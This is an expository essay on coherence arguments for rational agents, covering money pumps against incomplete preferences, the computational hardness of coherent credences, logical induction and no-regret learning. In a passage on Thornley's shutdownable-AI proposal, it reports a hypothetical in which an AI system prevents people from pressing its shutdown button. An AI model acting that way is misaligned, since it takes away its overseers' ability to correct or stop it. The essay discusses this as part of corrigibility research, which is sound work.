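Thornley focuses on completeness, and argues that money pumps give us little reason to expect advanced agents to satisfy it. Suppose a traveller has a voucher for a week by the sea and has no preference between that and a week in the mountains. If she is indifferent, adding $20 to either voucher would make her prefer that one. If she still has no preference after the $20 is added, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap. She has to choose when someone offers her both, but her choice does not show that she ranks them equally.

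*The shape of incomplete preferences* (Nau 2006) showed that if an agent's preferences violate completeness but satisfy the other axioms in a standard list, a set of expected-utility functions, rather than a single function, represents them. She prefers one option to another when every function in the set ranks it higher. The traveller might have one function that values the sea at $300 and the mountains at $200, another with these values reversed, and all the weighted averages of the two. She then prefers either week with more than $100 added to the other week alone. If less than $100 is added, she has no preference.

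This gap can cost her money. In a money pump that the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested, an opponent first offers her the mountain voucher for her sea voucher, then offers the sea voucher back for the mountain voucher and $20. Neither trade goes against her preferences. If she makes both, she ends up with the sea voucher and $20 less than if she had refused both.

A traveller who accepts whatever her preferences allow could pay almost $100 at every swap. If her gap were only $1 wide in each direction, each swap would cost her less than $1. A nearly complete agent therefore loses little per swap, but the opponent can repeat the swaps without limit, as with the man who ignored differences of less than a dollar.

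### Remembering what one has turned down

The traveller's preferences do not force her to make either trade. She can protect herself with a simple policy that Thornley proposes, under which an agent never chooses an option it considers worse than one it has already turned down. Once she has given up the sea week for the mountains, she refuses the sea week less $20 and keeps the mountain week, which is no worse to her than the voucher she started with.

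Thornley also proves that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what offers are coming, and it can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent turns down A and moves on to a choice between B and C. The policy would make it act against its preferences only if it ruled out B for being worse than A, and the agent preferred B to C. By transitivity, C would then also be worse than A. But the agent would not have turned down A if both B and C were worse, so this cannot happen.

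The AI researcher John Wentworth had suggested a simpler policy than Thornley's, which is to trade only for something strictly better than what one has. That also stops the opponent above. But suppose the opponent offers to swap the agent's sea voucher for the mountain voucher, and then to swap it back and add $20. Wentworth's agent refuses the first trade and misses a free $20. Thornley's policy, taken literally, does not prevent this mistake either, because an agent who keeps the sea voucher at the first offer has not yet turned anything down. To avoid it, she also has to compare whole plans in advance.

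Petersen, in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023), combines the two in a rule called Dynamic Strong Maximality. At each choice, the agent lists the plans still open to it and rules out any that is worse than another, and any it ranks equal to one already ruled out. If several remain, it avoids those that were worse than a plan available earlier. In the case of the missed $20, the first step rules out keeping the sea voucher, because another plan leads to the sea week plus $20. In Chang's money pump, the second step rules out buying back the sea week.

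Petersen proves that an agent following this rule never accepts a sure loss or forgoes a sure gain, so long as its preferences contain no cycle that includes a strict preference. The result also holds under uncertainty. If the agent picks the best plan at each point, the proof requires that the probability of an event not depend on what the agent plans to do afterwards. This condition is unnecessary if the agent reasons backwards from its last choice, but the agent must still consider its past options.

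The rule does not protect Jones, because she could avoid her loss only by refusing a trade she wanted at the time. The traveller has no such conflict, because she uses the rule only to choose among options that her preferences leave open.

Suppose a fair coin has decided which of two envelopes contains the sea voucher and which the mountain voucher, and somebody then adds $10 to the left one. The left envelope now offers the same chances as the right, plus $10. But whichever way the coin fell, the traveller has no preference between the contents of the two envelopes, so taking the right one is not a dominated strategy. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* argues that rationality still requires her to take the left, which is worth $260 on each of her utility functions, while the right is worth $250. An agent who takes the right envelope could therefore avoid every dominated strategy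 and still be further from the ideal than the traveller is.

### Does the traveller end up with complete preferences anyway?

An agent that keeps track of its past choices may start to look like an ordinary utility maximiser. Suppose the traveller will receive two vouchers. On Monday she can have either the sea plus $10 or the mountains, and on Friday she can have either the mountains plus $10 or the sea.

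| Monday | Friday | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Sea and $10 | Sea | Two sea weeks and $10 |
| Sea and $10 | Mountains and $10 | One week of each and $20 |
| Mountains | Sea | One week of each |
| Mountains | Mountains and $10 | Two mountain weeks and $10 |

If she knows about both choices in advance, Petersen's rule excludes only the third plan, which is $20 worse than the second. The first plan is best for someone who values a sea week at least $10 more than a mountain week, the fourth for someone with the opposite preference, and the second for someone in between. Whichever of these three she picks, an observer who saw only these two choices could take her for an expected-utility maximiser. If she forgets on Friday what she did on Monday, she may follow the third plan and lose $20. No fixed values for the two weeks would explain those choices. In this case, her preferences look incomplete to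 an observer only when she makes a costly mistake.

Petersen accepts that an agent's later choices can become predictable in this way, but denies that its preferences have become complete. Petersen compares the agent to a hungry and thirsty mule that cannot rank a bale of hay and a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking, we can tell which it will reach, although it was free to pick either. The traveller was likewise free to pick any of three plans, and offering her slightly more money for one of them would not have settled her choice. Somebody who valued a sea week $50 more than a mountain week would have had only one acceptable plan from the start.

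Whether this difference matters depends on what we want to use the agent for. Thornley hopes to use preferential gaps to design an AI system that people can shut down. If the system has no preference between outcomes where its shutdown button is pressed and outcomes where it isn't, it may have no reason to spend resources on influencing the button. A commenter on Petersen's article objected that such a system might arbitrarily choose a plan in which nobody presses the button, even though it found another plan equally acceptable, and then prevent people from pressing it. Petersen replied that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions to prevent this. An agent can avoid dominated strategies without meeting those conditions.

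Unforeseen offers restrict the agent's choices further. Suppose the traveller swaps the sea for the mountains, believing that this is the only offer, and the opponent then offers the sea week back for $20. An extended version of Petersen's rule requires her to refuse because of her earlier swap, although she has no preference between the two options.

Petersen proves a limit on how far this can go. Suppose the options divide into classes, and the agent can compare any two options in the same class but no two from different classes. However many surprises it meets, it will always have at least as many options to choose freely between as there are classes. This result does not cover the traveller, because it applies only when no amount of money could make options from different classes comparable. She cannot rank a sea week against a mountain week, but she prefers a sea week plus $150 to either.

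### A money pump that her preferences force on her

Chang's money pump only works if the traveller happens to make both trades. *Money-Pump Arguments* presents a stronger one, a series of four offers in which, Gustafsson argues, rationality requires the traveller to lose money. The traveller starts with the sea voucher and knows all the offers in advance.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses |
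|---|---|---|
| 1 | Sea week, less $10 | Goes on to offer 2 |
| 2 | Sea week, less $20 | Goes on to offer 3 |
| 3 | Mountain week | Goes on to offer 4 |
| 4 | Mountain week, less $10 | Sea week |

At the last offer, her preferences allow either answer. If she refuses the third offer, she might therefore end up paying $10 for a mountain week that she could have had for nothing. Gustafsson argues that she should accept the third offer as a precaution. At the second offer, she is then choosing between the sea week less $20 and the mountain week, and her preferences again allow either. For the same reason, she should pay $10 at the first offer, since she might end up paying $20 if she goes on. She therefore pays for a voucher that she could have kept for free by refusing every offer.

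The case for precaution depends on which choice was the mistake when someone passes up an option and ends up with a costlier version of it. Gustafsson holds that it cannot have been her last choice, because options that are no longer available should not affect what she does now, and she did not prefer the alternative she still had. The mistake must therefore have been passing up the cheaper version. Whether that was a mistake cannot depend on what she does later, so Gustafsson concludes that passing it up is irrational even if she goes on to choose something else.

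If the traveller follows Thornley's policy, she avoids the dominated strategy. She will not pay $10 for the mountain week at the fourth offer, because she refused it for free at the third. Nor will she pay $20 for the sea week after refusing it at $10. She can safely refuse the first offer, and she ends up with one of the two holidays for free.

Gustafsson objects that this policy makes her treat a sunk cost as a reason. By the fourth offer, the free mountain week is no longer available, and its absence gives her no reason to prefer the sea to the mountains less $10. But she needs no such reason, because her preferences permit her to choose the sea. On Gustafsson's account, neither answer to the fourth offer is irrational. Gustafsson denies, however, that rationality requires her to follow the policy, and therefore that the policy could make it rational to refuse the first offer. Oddly, this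 implies that she should pay $10 at the start even if she is certain that she would follow the policy later and that she would lose nothing by refusing.

Even if Gustafsson is right about rationality, the coherence argument also needs a claim about behaviour. Thornley observes that it must assume that advanced agents will ignore the options they have turned down. An agent that is good at avoiding losses has good reason to consider them. The dispute also affects the other axioms, because Gustafsson's arguments for transitivity, independence and continuity all rely on completeness. The argument against circles of strict preference does not need completeness, so it still applies to agents with gaps in their preferences.

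### What pressure against losses would produce

The coherence argument's second premise is plausible in a weaker form. Developers are likely to discard or correct a system that keeps losing resources, so competition should remove the weaknesses that cause the largest losses. But developers can respond only to losses that occur or that they test for. An agent may keep a weakness that no opponent can exploit, particularly if its developers could improve the agent more by working on something else.

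Pressure to avoid losses also doesn't determine which remedy an agent adopts. The traveller would be safe if she remembered what she has turned down, or if she closed the gap in her preferences by valuing each holiday at $250. An agent can always close such gaps if its preferences contain no cycle with a strict preference in it, because some complete and transitive ranking then agrees with all the preferences it already has. With complete preferences, the traveller can judge each offer by comparing the options in front of her, whereas Thornley's policy requires a record of the past.

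The record can be quite small. If her options differ only in destination and cash, she needs to remember just the best sea offer and the best mountain offer she has refused, because anything worse than a lesser offer is also worse than the best one. With fifty destinations she would need fifty numbers. If the holidays also differed in length, comfort and company, she might have to remember a great many offers, none better than another in every respect. An agent short of memory may therefore do better to complete its preferences, even arbitrarily. This is a reason to expect some bounded agents to resemble expected-utility maximisers, but it rests on limited memory rather than the danger of sure losses.

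Foresight is also demanding. Suppose the traveller swaps the sea week for the mountains, the mountain hotel unexpectedly closes, and she can now have the sea week minus either $20 or $30. Thornley's policy forbids both options, since both are worse than the sea week she gave up. The proof that the policy never conflicts with her preferences assumes that she knew what was coming. Petersen's rule works better here because it first eliminates the $30 option and considers the past only if several plans remain.

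Even if competition did produce expected-utility maximisers, we could predict little about their behaviour from that fact alone. Any series of choices maximises some utility function if we describe the outcomes in enough detail. Even Jones's three trades make sense if she values vanilla more at the end of the afternoon than at the start. Gustafsson excludes such descriptions by limiting what a rational agent may care about. An argument about artificial agents would need similar limits, based on evidence about the goals those agents have. The inference that they will seek power or resist shutdown depends on those goals.

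An agent can therefore be safe from dominated strategies and still be far from the ideal. If the traveller's two utility functions differed by a million dollars instead of a hundred, she would be further from having a single utility function, but Petersen's rule would protect her just as well. The size of the gap matters for an agent that forgets its past choices, because the gap limits how much an opponent can charge for each swap. But if the traveller has enough memory and foresight to follow the rule, an opponent can't be sure of taking anything from her, however wide the gap.

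## Can a bounded agent be safe from opponents no more powerful than itself?

The traveller who could not rank her holidays protected herself by comparing plans, which takes memory and foresight. An agent who wants coherent credences must also know how propositions are logically related, and no finite amount of reasoning can work out enough of these relations. But her opponents also need logical knowledge to find the bets that make up a Dutch book. If they are as limited as she is, they may not find the Dutch books she cannot avoid.

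### Why coherence requires all of logic

If the 87,653rd decimal digit of π is a 7, it is a 7 in every possible world, so the claim that it is a 7 follows from any other claim, including 1 + 1 = 2. A coherent agent is at least as confident in a claim as in anything that implies it, so she must be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) gives this example and traces the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who recognised it in 1950.

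An agent who meets this demand is logically omniscient, meaning that she knows everything that follows from what she knows. No machine can meet it, because no computer program can give credence 1 to every theorem of arithmetic and credence 0 to every statement that arithmetic refutes.

Savage's bettor, who gives each possible value of a remote digit of π a credence of 0.1, is therefore 0.9 away from coherence and nine times as exploitable as the careless woman, though only by someone who knows the digit. Ellery Eells argued more generally in 1990 that, on de Finetti's definition, an opponent needs to know only one logical fact that an agent lacks to exploit that agent. Ian Hacking had already proposed in 1967 that what a person knows should determine which possibilities count. Both philosophers wanted a weaker condition that limited reasoners could meet.

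### The opponent has to do the logic too

Coherence is hard to check even when every proposition is a simple combination of yes-or-no facts. With *n* facts there are up to 2ⁿ possible worlds, and the agent is coherent if some assignment of probabilities to those worlds yields all her credences. Computer scientists call this problem probabilistic satisfiability. If she is coherent and has credences in *m* propositions, a list of at most *m* + 1 worlds and their probabilities is enough to prove it. The list is short and easy to check, so the problem is in NP, the class of problems whose positive answers have short, easily checked proofs.

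Dragonevskiy cites a 1988 result that probabilistic satisfiability is NP-complete, so it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP. An agent who is certain of a complicated formula is coherent only if some combination of facts makes the formula true, and checking whether one does is the standard example of an NP-complete problem. In the worst case, the running time of every known method for such problems grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that no polynomial-time method exists.

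Settling for an approximate answer doesn't remove the difficulty. Imagine a long list of claims like "it rains on Monday, or it stays dry on Tuesday, or it rains on Friday", each about three different facts. If coin tosses settled all the facts, each claim would have a 7/8 chance of being true. Johan Håstad proved in 2001 that it is NP-hard to distinguish lists whose claims can all be true together from lists in which at most slightly more than 7/8 of them can be.

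Suppose an agent has credence 0.95 in every claim on such a list. If all the claims can be true together, she is coherent. She could give probability 0.6 to a world where they all hold and spread the other 0.4 over worlds picked by coin tosses, where each claim has a 7/8 chance of being true. Her credence in each claim is then 0.6 + 0.4 × 7/8 = 0.95. If barely more than 7/8 of the claims can be true together, an opponent who sells her equal bets on all of them takes in 0.95 per unit staked and pays back little more than 0.875, for a certain profit of almost 0.075. But if all the claims can be true together, the opponent may lose 0.05 per unit on the same bets. The opponent can't tell which case they are in without solving the problem that Håstad proved hard.

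Computing with credences is no easier than checking them. A Bayesian network is a standard way of storing a large set of credences compactly. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved in 1993 that it is NP-hard to estimate conditional probabilities in such a network to within any fixed error smaller than 0.5. An agent can guarantee an error of at most 0.5 by always answering 0.5.

### A book that needs three bets

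A host has invited Anna, Ben and Clara to dinner, and for each guest, she has credence 0.5 that the guest will come. Because of a quarrel, she is certain that exactly one of Anna and Ben will come. For similar reasons, she is certain that exactly one of Ben and Clara will come, and exactly one of Anna and Clara.

Someone who considers only two guests at a time will find nothing wrong with her credences. For Anna and Ben, they fit an even chance that only Anna comes and an even chance that only Ben comes, so that exactly one of them is certain to come. The same holds for the other two pairs. But among three guests, at least two must either both come or both stay away, so at most two of the three claims that exactly one of a pair comes can be true. An opponent sells her a bet on each claim for 1, which returns 1 if the claim is true. She pays 3 and gets back at most 2, so she loses at least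 a third of her total stake.

An agent's credences are locally coherent at level *k* if every group of *k* credences is coherent on its own. The host's credences are locally coherent at level 2 but not at level 3. Dragonevskiy ranks opponents by how many propositions they can combine in one book, counting only groups connected by some rule of inference. The most an opponent of rank *k* can guarantee winning per unit staked is the distance from coherence of the agent's least coherent group of that size. This follows from applying the equivalence of exploitability and distance to each group separately.

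For any fixed rung, the number of groups grows only polynomially with the number of propositions. With 100 propositions there are 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triples, which a computer can check quickly, but there are about 17 trillion groups of ten. This assumes the opponent already knows which combinations of answers are possible within each group. Finding out whether even a single proposition can be true may take too long if the proposition is complicated enough.

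Some incoherence gives a sure profit only to opponents who can combine many bets. Suppose the host's seating plan puts 101 guests in a ring, and she is certain that exactly one of each pair of neighbours will come. Going round the ring, the guests would have to alternate between coming and staying away, which is impossible with an odd number of guests. Any 100 of her 101 claims can be true together, so an opponent who combines 100 bets or fewer cannot be sure of a profit. Combining all 101 bets guarantees a profit of just under 1% of the total stake.

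The loss on a higher rung can be larger than that. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that in long random lists of the three-part claims about the weather, every small group of claims can be true together, even if the list is so long that barely more than 7/8 of all its claims can be true at once. An agent who was certain of every claim would be safe from small books but would lose almost an eighth of her stake to a book on the whole list.

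Local repairs still help. Dragonevskiy proves that if an agent moves her credences to the nearest set that satisfies the constraints of a given rung, her Brier score improves in every possible world, even if she remains incoherent on higher rungs. Another result limits how fast confidence can fall over a long argument. Suppose an agent has credence 0.99 in a starting point and reasons from it in 20 steps, each adding a premise in which she also has credence 0.99. If her credences may violate each rule of inference by up to 0.005, her doubt about the conclusion is at most 0.01 + 20 × (0.01 + 0.005) = 0.31. If her credence in the conclusion is below 0.69, she has violated at least one rule by more than 0.005, and an opponent who checks single steps can find the violation.

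Dragonevskiy has also used these opponents to train language models. A second program searches for small books against the model's stated credences, and training penalises the model for the profit they yield. In early runs, exploitability on claims and their negations fell by two orders of magnitude, but half the runs ended in uninformative answers until Dragonevskiy added a term that rewards calibration. The ladder suggests that a model trained against one rung should not become coherent on the next, but the improvement carried over to a higher-level pattern not included in the training. A larger model showed near-zero incoherence but was also nearly certain on most questions, so some of the apparent success may be overconfidence. These are one researcher's results on models of up to 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards.

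### Gambles that an agent can check quickly

An ideally rational agent accepts every gamble that cannot lose and rejects every gamble that must lose. When a gamble depends on continuous quantities, such as tomorrow's temperature or the price of wheat, there are infinitely many outcomes to check. Benavoli, Facchini and colleagues (2017), in *Sum-Of-Squares for bounded rationality*, point out that even when the payoff is a polynomial, deciding whether it can ever be negative is NP-hard. They require an agent to accept only gambles she can efficiently recognise as safe.

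Their example is a gamble that pays 4*x*⁴ + 4*x*³*y* − 3*x*²*y*² + 5*y*⁴, where *x* and *y* are the unknown quantities. Two of the terms can be negative, so the gamble looks risky. But the payoff equals

(2*x*² − 2*y*² + *xy*)² + (*y*² + 2*xy*)²,

and a sum of squares is never negative. A computer can search for such a rewriting efficiently, so the bounded agent must accept this gamble. Her prices work in the same way. The most she will pay for a gamble is the largest amount she can subtract from it and still prove, with the help of gambles she already accepts, that she cannot lose. Because she can prove less than the ideal agent, she never offers more than the ideal agent would if both started from the same accepted gambles.

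The test misses some safe gambles. One example is a gamble that pays *x*⁴*y*² + *x*²*y*⁴ − 3*x*²*y*² + 1, a polynomial Theodore Motzkin published in 1967. The polynomial is never negative, but it is not a sum of squares, and adding a constant doesn't make it one. The bounded agent may therefore refuse the gamble even as a gift. She may also agree to pay out this amount plus 1, which loses her at least 1 whatever happens, and the test would not detect her mistake. An opponent who relies on the same test would not recognise the trade as a certain profit either.

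### A market in mathematical claims

The ladder and the sum-of-squares test both describe an agent at a single moment. Garrabrant and colleagues describe an agent who keeps thinking, as do her opponents. They treat her credences as market prices. She posts a price between 0 and 1 for every sentence in a formal language, such as the language of arithmetic, and revises the prices daily. A share in a sentence is worth 1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false. A theorem prover slowly works through the consequences of the axioms, and she tries to price sentences well long before it reaches them.

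Each opponent is a computer program, called a trader, that decides every day how many shares to buy and sell at the posted prices. On day *n*, a trader may run for a number of steps polynomial in *n*, such as *n*² or *n*¹⁰, so its time limit grows each day, but not exponentially.

Garrabrant and colleagues value a trader's holdings each day in every world that the theorem prover has not yet ruled out. The trader exploits the market if these values never fall below some fixed floor but rise without limit. Suppose the agent always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 0.50, and a trader buys one share a day. Until the proof arrives, the trader might lose everything it has spent. Once it arrives, the trader gains 0.50 on every share, including those it buys later, so its profit grows without limit after a period in which it could lose only a limited amount.

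This definition also covers bets that nobody can ever settle. The axioms can prove that at least one of two sentences is true without ever proving either one. Suppose a trader buys ten shares in each sentence, at 0.20 a share for one and 0.30 for the other, paying 5 in total. Once the prover establishes that at least one sentence is true, the shares are worth at least 10 in every remaining world. The trader then has a guaranteed profit of at least 5, although neither sentence ever pays out.

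A logical inductor is a market that no polynomial-time trader can exploit. This condition is weaker than de Finetti's because it allows any finite loss and any Dutch book that takes too long to find.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. The algorithm simulates the traders and sets prices they cannot exploit.

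The algorithm needs a list of all the traders, which it builds by pairing every possible program with every possible polynomial time limit. If a program overruns its limit on some day, the algorithm treats it as making no trade that day.

Some of these traders would run up unlimited losses, which could offset the gains of a successful one if the algorithm added up all their trades. The algorithm therefore gives each trader a budget and scales down any trade that could push its total losses past that budget. Since nobody knows how large a budget a successful trader needs, the algorithm runs one copy of every trader with a budget of 1, another with a budget of 2, and so on. A trader that exploits the market has limited losses by definition, so with a large enough budget its copy trades exactly as the original would.

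The algorithm then combines all the copies into a single trader by multiplying the trades of the *k*th trader's copy with budget *b* by 2⁻⁽ᵏ⁺ᵇ⁾ and adding up the results. With these weights, the copies can lose at most 2 in total. If one copy gains without limit, the combined trader does too, because a fixed fraction of an unlimited gain is still unlimited. The agent can therefore protect herself from every trader on the list by protecting herself from this one.

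The day's prices can be adjusted by a rule that raises the price of each sentence the combined trader would buy and lowers the price of each it would sell. The change equals the number of shares traded, except that prices stay between 0 and 1. If the trades vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that the rule leaves some list of prices unchanged. For example, if the trader would buy 0.7 − *p* shares of a sentence at price *p*, the rule leaves a price of 0.7 unchanged. At a fixed point, the trader buys only sentences priced at 1 and sells only those priced at 0, and neither kind of trade can make money. The algorithm searches for fractions close enough to a fixed point that the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ on day *n*. Its total gain is then less than 1, so neither it nor any trader on the list exploits the market.

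The continuity condition excludes traders that react to infinitely small changes in price. Without it, a sentence that is true exactly when its own price today is below 0.5 would have no stable price. A trader could buy whenever the price was below 0.5 and sell whenever it was not, and would be right each time. If a trader has to switch gradually from buying to selling, there is a price in between at which it neither buys nor sells, and the agent can post that price.

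### What the prices learn about π

Suppose the sentence for day *n* is that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that the positions of these digits grow too quickly for any trader to compute the digits in time. Suppose too that no efficient method can select a subset of these digits in which 7s are more or less common than one in ten. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that the price of each day's sentence then approaches 0.10 as *n* grows. If the price stayed near 0.15, a trader could profit by selling one share in each sentence. After a thousand sales, it would have taken in about 150 and would owe about 100. It could limit its risk by waiting for old bets to settle before making new ones. Once the theorem prover works out a digit, the price of the sentence about that digit moves to 0 or 1.

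The agent also learns how claims are related before she can tell which of them are true. Each digit has exactly one value from 0 to 9, so the prices of the ten corresponding sentences should add up to 1. As *n* grows, the sum on day *n* for that day's digit approaches 1. Otherwise a trader could keep selling all ten shares when they cost too much in total, or buying all ten when they cost too little. She would learn to avoid the host's mistake in the same way if she met an endless series of dinner parties, but this doesn't protect her at the first one.

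If the sentences in an easily generated sequence are all theorems, the price of the *n*th sentence on day *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, however long the proofs are. Garrabrant and colleagues imagine a slow program that always outputs 0, 1 or 2, although this can't be proved in general from the axioms. Proving it for the *n*th input may require running the program, which could take far longer than *n* days. The agent still becomes almost certain of the *n*th case by day *n*, because otherwise a trader could repeatedly buy cheap shares and profit once the proofs arrived.

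Each price also settles down in the long run, since otherwise a trader could buy whenever it was low and sell whenever it was high. The limiting prices are fully coherent. Over time, the gap between the agent's current prices and the prices she expects to post later shrinks to zero. A gap of this kind let an opponent exploit the woman who planned to update wrongly on seeing clouds.

### What the guarantee leaves open

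None of these results guarantees that the agent is safe by any particular date. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that one could take a logical inductor, set every price to 0 on day 23, and still have a logical inductor. On that day a trader could buy a million shares in "1 + 1 = 2" for nothing, but the agent's loss would be finite and so would not violate the definition.

Their own algorithm does cap each trader's winnings, but the cap is high. The combined trader gains less than 1, and the other copies lose at most 2 in total, so the *k*th trader on the list, with a budget of *b*, gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ. For the 20th trader with a budget of 1, that is about 6.3 million. The list contains every program, so a useful trading program might appear much further down, where the cap is higher still.

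No one can calculate how long the agent will take to learn. Suppose we could compute, for any sentence and any threshold below 1, a day after which the price must exceed that threshold if the sentence is a theorem. We could then decide whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof while checking its price against each threshold after the computed day. The price of a sentence that is not a theorem settles below 1, so it would eventually fail one of these checks. But no procedure can decide which sentences of arithmetic are theorems, so we cannot compute these days.

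The algorithm is also far too slow to use, because it simulates an ever-growing collection of traders and finds its prices by trying one list of fractions after another. It cannot focus its computation on the sentences that matter for a decision. Garrabrant and colleagues left open whether a faster version, with simple traders and a limited subject, would work in practice.

Traders with more computing power may profit without limit. One that could work out remote digits of π in time could buy shares in true sentences about them at 0.10 and collect 1 on each. A logical inductor for arithmetic also cannot run in polynomial time. If it did, a trader with a slightly larger polynomial limit could compute the day's prices in advance. It could then trade on a sentence that is true exactly when the sentence's own price is below 0.5, buying a share if the price is below 0.5 and selling one otherwise.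 It would make at least 0.50 each time. This trader satisfies the continuity condition because it submits a fixed order that does not depend on the posted price. The agent is therefore safe only from traders that lack the time to predict her prices, so she must be more powerful than they are.

### Admitting to incoherence about mathematics

Seidenfeld, Schervish and Kadane (2019), in *Rates of Incoherence and IP Theory (again!)*, keep de Finetti's standard and accept that people who are uncertain about mathematics fail to meet it. They reject proposals to weaken the logic that coherence requires, because a real person's ignorance need not follow any of the weakened rules. They also consider a trick of Good's in which a statistician's assistant hides some of what she knows.

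In their example, the assistant picks random points in a circle and counts how many fall inside a square whose corners lie on the circle. The square covers 2/π of the circle, or about 0.63662. The assistant tells the statistician only that the points fall in some region of unknown size, so she can be uncertain about that size without being incoherent. After 10¹⁶ points, someone who knows what the region is can infer from her credences that the sixth decimal of π is almost certainly a 2. But somebody must first work out exactly what to hide from her.

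Seidenfeld and colleagues propose that she keep her knowledge, admit that she is incoherent, and track how incoherent she is. For a quantity whose value is fixed by mathematics, they measure her incoherence as the gap between her price and the true value, which is her sure loss per unit staked. If she starts by valuing 2/π at 0.5, the gap is 0.137. If she then applies Bayes' rule to the random points as if she were coherent, the gap typically falls to about 0.05 after 100 points and 0.005 after 10,000. They prove that, with probability one, the gap shrinks to zero as the number of points grows.

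Unlike the guarantees for logical inductors, this measure reflects partial progress on a single calculation. But the agent cannot calculate her score without knowing the answer, and the measure assumes an opponent who already knows it. By this standard, a credence of 0.1 in the true value of a remote digit is a large error, although a logical inductor approaches that same credence because no trader within its limits can do better.

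### From prices to decisions

Seidenfeld and colleagues also complain that the weakened versions of coherence don't explain how to make decisions. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, provide an explanation for agents who face a long series of choices. Each time, the agent picks an option and estimates its reward. The theory replaces traders with hypotheses, which are efficient programs that recommend an option and predict its reward.

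The agent must meet two requirements under the theory. First, her estimates must not exceed her rewards on average in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps predicting higher rewards than she estimates, she must keep testing its recommendations from time to time. She may ignore it the rest of the time only if the rewards in those tests fall short of its predictions. Suppose she can repeatedly choose between a sure 0.15 and a bet that pays 1 if a remote digit of π is a 7. A hypothesis that recommends the bet and predicts a reward of 0.50 will fail its tests, since the bet pays 0.10 on average. If she estimated only 0.10 for each choice, a hypothesis that recommended the sure 0.15 and predicted exactly that would pass, so she could not keep accepting less than 0.15 on average.

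She needs these tests because she sees only the reward of the option she chose. In contrast, the theorem prover eventually reveals which theorems a logical inductor priced too low, even if no one traded them. Tests can cost her money, but she can make them rare enough that their average cost shrinks to zero. The theory also covers games in which other players predict what she will do, so her rewards depend on how she reasons as well as what she picks. The theory's requirements apply only in the long run, whereas regret guarantees limit how far an agent can fall behind after a given number of rounds.

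## Does learning from past results protect an agent in repeated play?

Logical induction protects an agent only in the long run. An agent who faces the same kind of choice many times can use a much simpler rule that gives a guarantee for a fixed number of rounds. To follow it, the agent keeps one running total for each action and needs no credences.

### Regret and the multiplicative weights rule

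Suppose an agent picks one of *K* actions in each of *T* rounds. After each round, she learns the payoff, between 0 and 1, that each action would have given. Her regret is the total payoff of the best single action over all *T* rounds minus her own total payoff. A learner is "no-regret" if her regret grows more slowly than *T*, whatever the payoffs, so her average regret per round shrinks to zero.

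The best-known rule of this kind is multiplicative weights. Every action starts with a weight of 1. After each round, the agent multiplies each action's weight by *e* to the power *ηr*, where *r* is that action's payoff in the round and *η* is a small number called the learning rate. She then picks her next action at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights.

With her utilities divided by 10, the woman with the umbrella gets 0.6 from carrying it in rain and 0.8 from carrying it on a dry day. Leaving it behind gives her 0 in rain and 1 on a dry day. If it rains three days in ten, carrying it gives her 0.04 more per day on average. With a learning rate of 0.0235, her odds of carrying the umbrella are about 2.6 to 1 after 1,000 days and 12,000 to 1 after 10,000 days.

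With a suitable learning rate, the rule's expected regret is at most √(*T* ln *K* / 2). For two actions and 10,000 rounds, this is about 59, or 0.006 per round. The proof bounds the growth of the sum of the weights, which starts at *K*. If the best action earns *B* in total, its weight alone reaches *e* to the power *ηB*, so the logarithm of the sum rises by at least *ηB* − ln *K*. By Hoeffding's lemma, the logarithm rises in each round by at most *η* times the agent's expected payoff, plus *η*²/8. If her expected total is *A*, the logarithm therefore rises by at most *ηA* + *η*²*T*/8 over all rounds. Together, the two bounds imply that *B* − *A* is at most ln *K*/*η* + *ηT*/8, which is smallest when *η* = √(8 ln *K* / *T*).

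The proof makes no assumption about where the payoffs come from, so an opponent who knows the rule may choose them, as long as he doesn't see the agent's random pick first. The rule therefore gives even an incoherent agent some protection. The careless woman, with credence 0.6 in rain and 0.6 in no rain, would lose 2,000 if she bought her losing pair of bets every day for 10,000 days. If she instead used multiplicative weights to choose between buying and refusing, her credences would be just as incoherent, but she would lose only about 29 in expectation and would hardly ever buy after the first 1,000 days.

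### A seller who gives first and charges later

An agent has low regret when no fixed action would have done much better against the payoffs that occurred. Regret doesn't account for how those payoffs would have changed if the agent had learned differently, and an opponent who understands her learning rule can choose his moves to exploit it.

*Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) showed how much a seller can gain this way. It studied "mean-based" learners, which almost never pick an action whose running total of payoffs is well behind the best one. Multiplicative weights and several other standard rules are mean-based. In the paper's example, a seller offers one item per round to a buyer who values it at 0.25 in half the rounds, 0.50 in a quarter and 1 in the rest. She knows her value before she bids and keeps separate running totals for each value.

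Say there are 12,000 rounds, and the items are worth 6,000 in total to the buyer. A seller who charges the same price throughout can earn at most 3,000, at a price of 0.25, 0.50 or 1. Suppose the seller instead lets her bid 0, which gets her nothing, or 1, which gets her the item. He charges nothing for a bid of 1 in the first 6,000 rounds and the full 1 after that.

| Value of the item | Buys until round | Gain while it is free | Loss afterwards | Paid to the seller |
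|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 8,000 | 750 | 750 | 1,000 |
| 0.50 | 12,000 | 750 | 750 | 1,500 |
| 1 | 12,000 | 1,500 | 0 | 1,500 |

When the item is worth 0.25, a bid of 1 gains the buyer 0.25 in each free round and costs her 0.75 in each later one, so the bid's running total takes 2,000 rounds to fall back to zero. When the item is worth 0.50, the total reaches zero only at the end. The seller earns 4,000, a third more than the best fixed price would bring him. Yet the buyer has almost no regret, because at each value, neither always bidding 0 nor always bidding 1 would have earned her more.

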